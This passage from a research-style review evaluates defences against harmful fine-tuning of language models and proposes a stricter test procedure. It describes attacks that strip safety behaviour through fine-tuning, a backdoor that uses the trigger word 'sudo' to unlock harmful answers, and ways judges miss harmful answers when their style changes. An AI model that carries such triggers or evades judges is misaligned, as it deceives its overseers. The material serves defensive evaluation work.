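| 50% | 71.3 | 49.2 | 75.0 | 0.9 |

At 10%, Lisa and Booster look equally good. At 30%, Booster does worse than no defence.

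### What the defences do besides choosing data

None of these scores measures the value of the safety data alone, because every method also constrains the training or changes what the model trains on. The table includes PACT, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*.

| Method | What it does | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa | Limits how far the weights move during the customer's fine-tuning | Safety examples, which the model trains on alongside the customer's data |
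| Booster | Penalises harmful directions of weight change during safety training | In Ham's tests, 5,000 refusals and 5,000 ordinary answers |
| SBR | Keeps the model's internal response to harmful requests close to the original | Eight harmful requests without answers |
| PACT | Keeps the probabilities of 50 tokens, such as "cannot", close to the original | Harmful questions, used to identify the tokens |
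| Refusal teacher | Filters the customer's data and teaches the customer's model to refuse | 5,000 refusals and 5,000 ordinary answers |

SBR adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h_\theta(x_k)-h_0(x_k)\rVert^2.$$

Here *x*ₖ is one of *K* harmful requests, and *h* is the model's last internal representation before it chooses a token. The subscript 0 marks the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With even one randomly chosen request, the harmful score fell from 67.8 to about 6. This suggests that protection can spread across subjects. However, every candidate was a harmful request, as in the earlier experiment with single refusals.

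Much of the refusal teacher's low score comes from filtering. When Ham and colleagues added a filter of similar accuracy to the competing defences, every defence scored below 3 at every proportion of harmful data, and so did a model with only the filter. That filter was trained on BeaverTails, the same dataset used for the attack, so it might catch fewer harmful examples from other sources.

### Why outside checks are needed

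Researchers who test their own method choose the task, the attack and the settings. Lu and colleagues tried five strengths of SBR's penalty but ran two rival defences, Lisa and Booster, at their published settings, which may not suit another model or a longer attack. Their results also appear to contain a copying error. Three of the four harmful scores for Vaccine, another rival, are identical on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the average printed for Qwen fits only the Llama scores.

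A defence that works on one model can also fail on another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, treated AsFT as the best existing defence. They reported an average harmful score of 14.4% for it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 3.6% for their own method. When Wang and colleagues tested AsFT, the attack success rate was 7% on Llama-3.2-1B and 95% on Llama-3.1-8B. With PACT, the rate was lower on both models, at 4% and 0%, but it was 29.5% on Qwen2.5-7B.

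In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) independently tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. They ran nine attacks on each model, trying 40 settings for each attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model, defended or not, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

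This test is harsher than the tests by Ham's group and in *Safety Anchor*, because the attacker controls the whole training process. SBR, PACT, Lisa and the refusal teacher work only if the provider applies them during fine-tuning, so an attacker with the weights could leave them out. The result is therefore weak evidence about how those four perform on a fine-tuning service, but it shows that publishers of open weights shouldn't rely on a developer's own test. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while the best defence in outside tests lasted only several hundred steps.

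### The test procedure

Before seeing any results, the builder should write down the attack's settings, including the harmful examples, their share of the training data, the number of training passes and the learning rate. The builder must test at least two shares, because Booster's results differed between 10% and 30%. Training should last as long as any customer could make it, because several defences in *Safety Anchor* had harmful scores above 30 within ten passes. A publisher of open weights should also let the simulated attacker search for the best settings, as Hossain and colleagues did.

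One version of the attack should include a hidden trigger, because a test without one can miss nearly all the damage. Lu and colleagues added the word "sudo" to half of the harmful requests and paired those with harmful answers, while they paired the other half with refusals. The undefended model's harmful score was 3.2 on test requests without the trigger and 65.68 on those with it.

Next, the builder should take the test prompts from a different source than the safety set and, preferably, the attack. Lu's and Ham's groups both attacked and tested with BeaverTails, although they used separate examples. Wang's group attacked with AdvBench and tested PACT on three other collections. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B with PACT gave harmful answers to 9.27% of requests from one collection, StrongREJECT, and 29.5% from another, HarmBench, so reporting only the StrongREJECT result would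 have made the defence look much more effective.

The builder should also test the model on whole harm categories that are kept out of the safety set and any filter or list of reference requests. SBR's 24 candidate requests cover bombs, drugs, theft and hacking, and the attack data also covers bombs, drugs and theft, so *Safety Anchor* doesn't test protection on new subjects. Lu and colleagues found that harmful requests produced similar internal representations, while harmless ones lay further away, and they concluded that this is why one request is enough. But their harmless requests all came from one sentiment-labelling task, so the distance may partly reflect differences in prompt layout.

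The procedure then needs a run with no harmful examples, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, and a filter would find nothing harmful to remove. General instruction data, such as Alpaca, is a harder test than news classification. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on news classification raised its attack success rate on HarmBench only from 7% to 8%, so a defence could pass that test without doing anything.

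A low harmful score is worth little if the model is no longer useful. In Ham's tests, a defence called LDIFS reduced the harmful score on the mathematics task from 16.2 to 4.1, but accuracy fell from 39.9% to 16.7%. The refusal teacher kept accuracy high, but its filter misclassified 23% of the harmless requests in a general instruction set as harmful, and a customer with similar data would lose that share of their harmless examples. Neither *Safety Anchor* nor the PACT paper measures over-refusal. The builder can measure it with harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones, such as how a bank detects fraud, in both covered and uncovered categories.

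Finally, the builder should repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.

### How much of a result is chance

For a safety rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.992\times0.008}{2{,}500}}\approx0.0018.$$

A safety rate of 99.2% on 2,500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 98.9% to 99.5%. This interval accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for variation between training runs, which papers often leave out.

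Suppose the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of a single run's result is then √(0.18² + 1²), or 1.02 points. Testing the same model on 10,000 prompts reduces this only to 1.00 points. Training five models and testing each on the original 2,500 prompts reduces it to 0.48 points, so adding training runs helps much more than adding prompts.

Real variation can be far larger. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, using five seeds. They saved the models after each of five passes through the data and tested them on 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, with the same data and settings. The standard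 error from 440 prompts is about 2 percentage points at those rates.

Fraser and colleagues also got different scores when they tested the same model repeatedly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral. They recommend testing at every setting a user can choose. They also suggest that five runs of one model may be more informative than single runs of five models.

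Some methods are much less stable than others. Ham's group reports a harmful score of 37.1 ± 15.4 for a defence called Antidote with 2,500 customer examples, compared with 11.3 ± 1.6 for Lisa. On ordinary language tasks, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that the variance in accuracy over five seeds ranged from 0.07 on one task to 18.22 on another. A builder therefore can't use an error estimate from someone else's experiment.

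Asking each question once adds further noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single answer gives the wrong verdict on 7.6% of prompts. Verdicts flipped between samples 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Sampling several answers per prompt would reduce this error, but it can't replace repeating the training.

### Checking the judge

Repeated runs don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four model judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to attack prompts. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model that wrote the answers and the subject. The test was unusually hard because another judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The attacks also used prompts rather than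 fine-tuning. Still, a judge whose accuracy depends on the subject could distort any comparison between harm categories.

Judges can also mistake a sensitive subject for a harmful answer. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, people labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had missed three of the 186 harmful answers and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones because it reacted to topic words. Such a judge could score a model that learned to discuss fraud safely below one that learned to refuse in a single sentence.

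A model trained on rewritten text might surround harmful instructions with phrases about responsibility, and a judge might then accept them as safe. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing features of an answer, such as its style, could raise by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful answers that judges miss.

If a judge wrongly flags a fraction *f* of safe answers and misses a fraction *m* of harmful ones, the true harmful rate *h* and the measured rate *r* are related by

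$$r=h(1-m)+(1-h)f,\qquad h=\frac{r-f}{1-f-m}.$$

Suppose two models both give harmful answers 5% of the time, and the judge misses 1.6% of those. If it wrongly flags 14% of one model's safe answers and 4% of the other's, their measured rates will be about 18% and 9%. People should therefore label a random sample of answers from each model and category, without knowing which safety set the model trained on. The sample must include both accepted and flagged answers so that the judge's miss rate, *m*, can be estimated.

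### An experiment to isolate subject matter

Nobody has published a test that varies the subject of safety examples and holds everything else fixed. Such a test would need four sets of safety examples, one for each pairing of subject (security-sensitive or general) and wording (plain or safety-minded). All four should contain helpful answers to harmless questions, so that only the subject and the wording vary.

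| Topic | Question | Plain answer | Safety-minded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-sensitive | How do phishing emails get past spam filters? | Filters compare each message with known patterns, so a message with new wording may get through. | Filters miss some messages with new wording, so check the sender and report anything suspicious. |
| General | How do I sort a spreadsheet by date? | Select the table, open the Data menu, and choose to sort by the date column. | Save a backup first to protect your data, then sort the table by the date column. |

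Each set could have 500 examples, with the same average length across sets. The same model should write all the answers with the same number of calls per set, so that every set costs the same. For the plain answers, a list of neutral phrases could replace the safety phrases. A fifth set of ordinary refusals would show how the other four compare with common practice, and an undefended model would be the baseline.

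The researchers would divide the harm categories into two halves and take the safety examples from only one. The harmful fine-tuning would cover both halves equally, and the researchers would report the results for each half separately. Repeating the experiment with the halves swapped would show whether one half was easier to protect. The safety examples could come before, during or after the harmful fine-tuning, and each combination of half and timing needs five runs with different random seeds.

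That makes 125 training runs: 75 for the five sets at three points, five for the undefended model, and 45 to repeat the two security sets and the refusals with the halves swapped. At the earlier estimate of $3 for a long run on a small model, training would cost about $375. Testing would probably take longer than training, as it did in the Egida experiments.

The attack should be strong enough to keep most safety rates well below 100%, unlike the rates in Liu and colleagues' direct comparison. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, five runs of each of the four sets give a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points for the average effect of topic or wording. The margin is about 5.7 points for how much the effect of wording depends on the topic, so measuring that may take more runs.

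| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Security topics protect better, but only in covered categories | Subject matters and protection spreads poorly, so the set needs examples on every important category |
| Security topics protect better in both halves | Security topics strengthen safeguards in general |
| Safety-minded wording helps both topics equally, and topic makes no difference | Wording provides the protection, so the builder can use the cheaper topic |
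| Safety-minded wording helps general text much more than security text | Either the subject or the wording can supply the safety content |
| All four sets protect equally well, and better than no defence | Extra harmless examples provide the protection, whatever their subject or wording |
| Refusals protect better than all four sets | The kind of answer matters more than subject or wording |

The effect of subject matter could depend on when the safety examples are used. If examples about security helped only when used before harmful fine-tuning, for instance, the result would matter mainly to publishers of open weights.

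A builder with a fixed budget also needs to compare the two kinds of text at equal cost. By the earlier estimates, $3,930 would buy either 1,000 rewritten general texts or about 4,270 checked refusals on security-sensitive topics. Rewritten texts could therefore give more protection per example but less per dollar.
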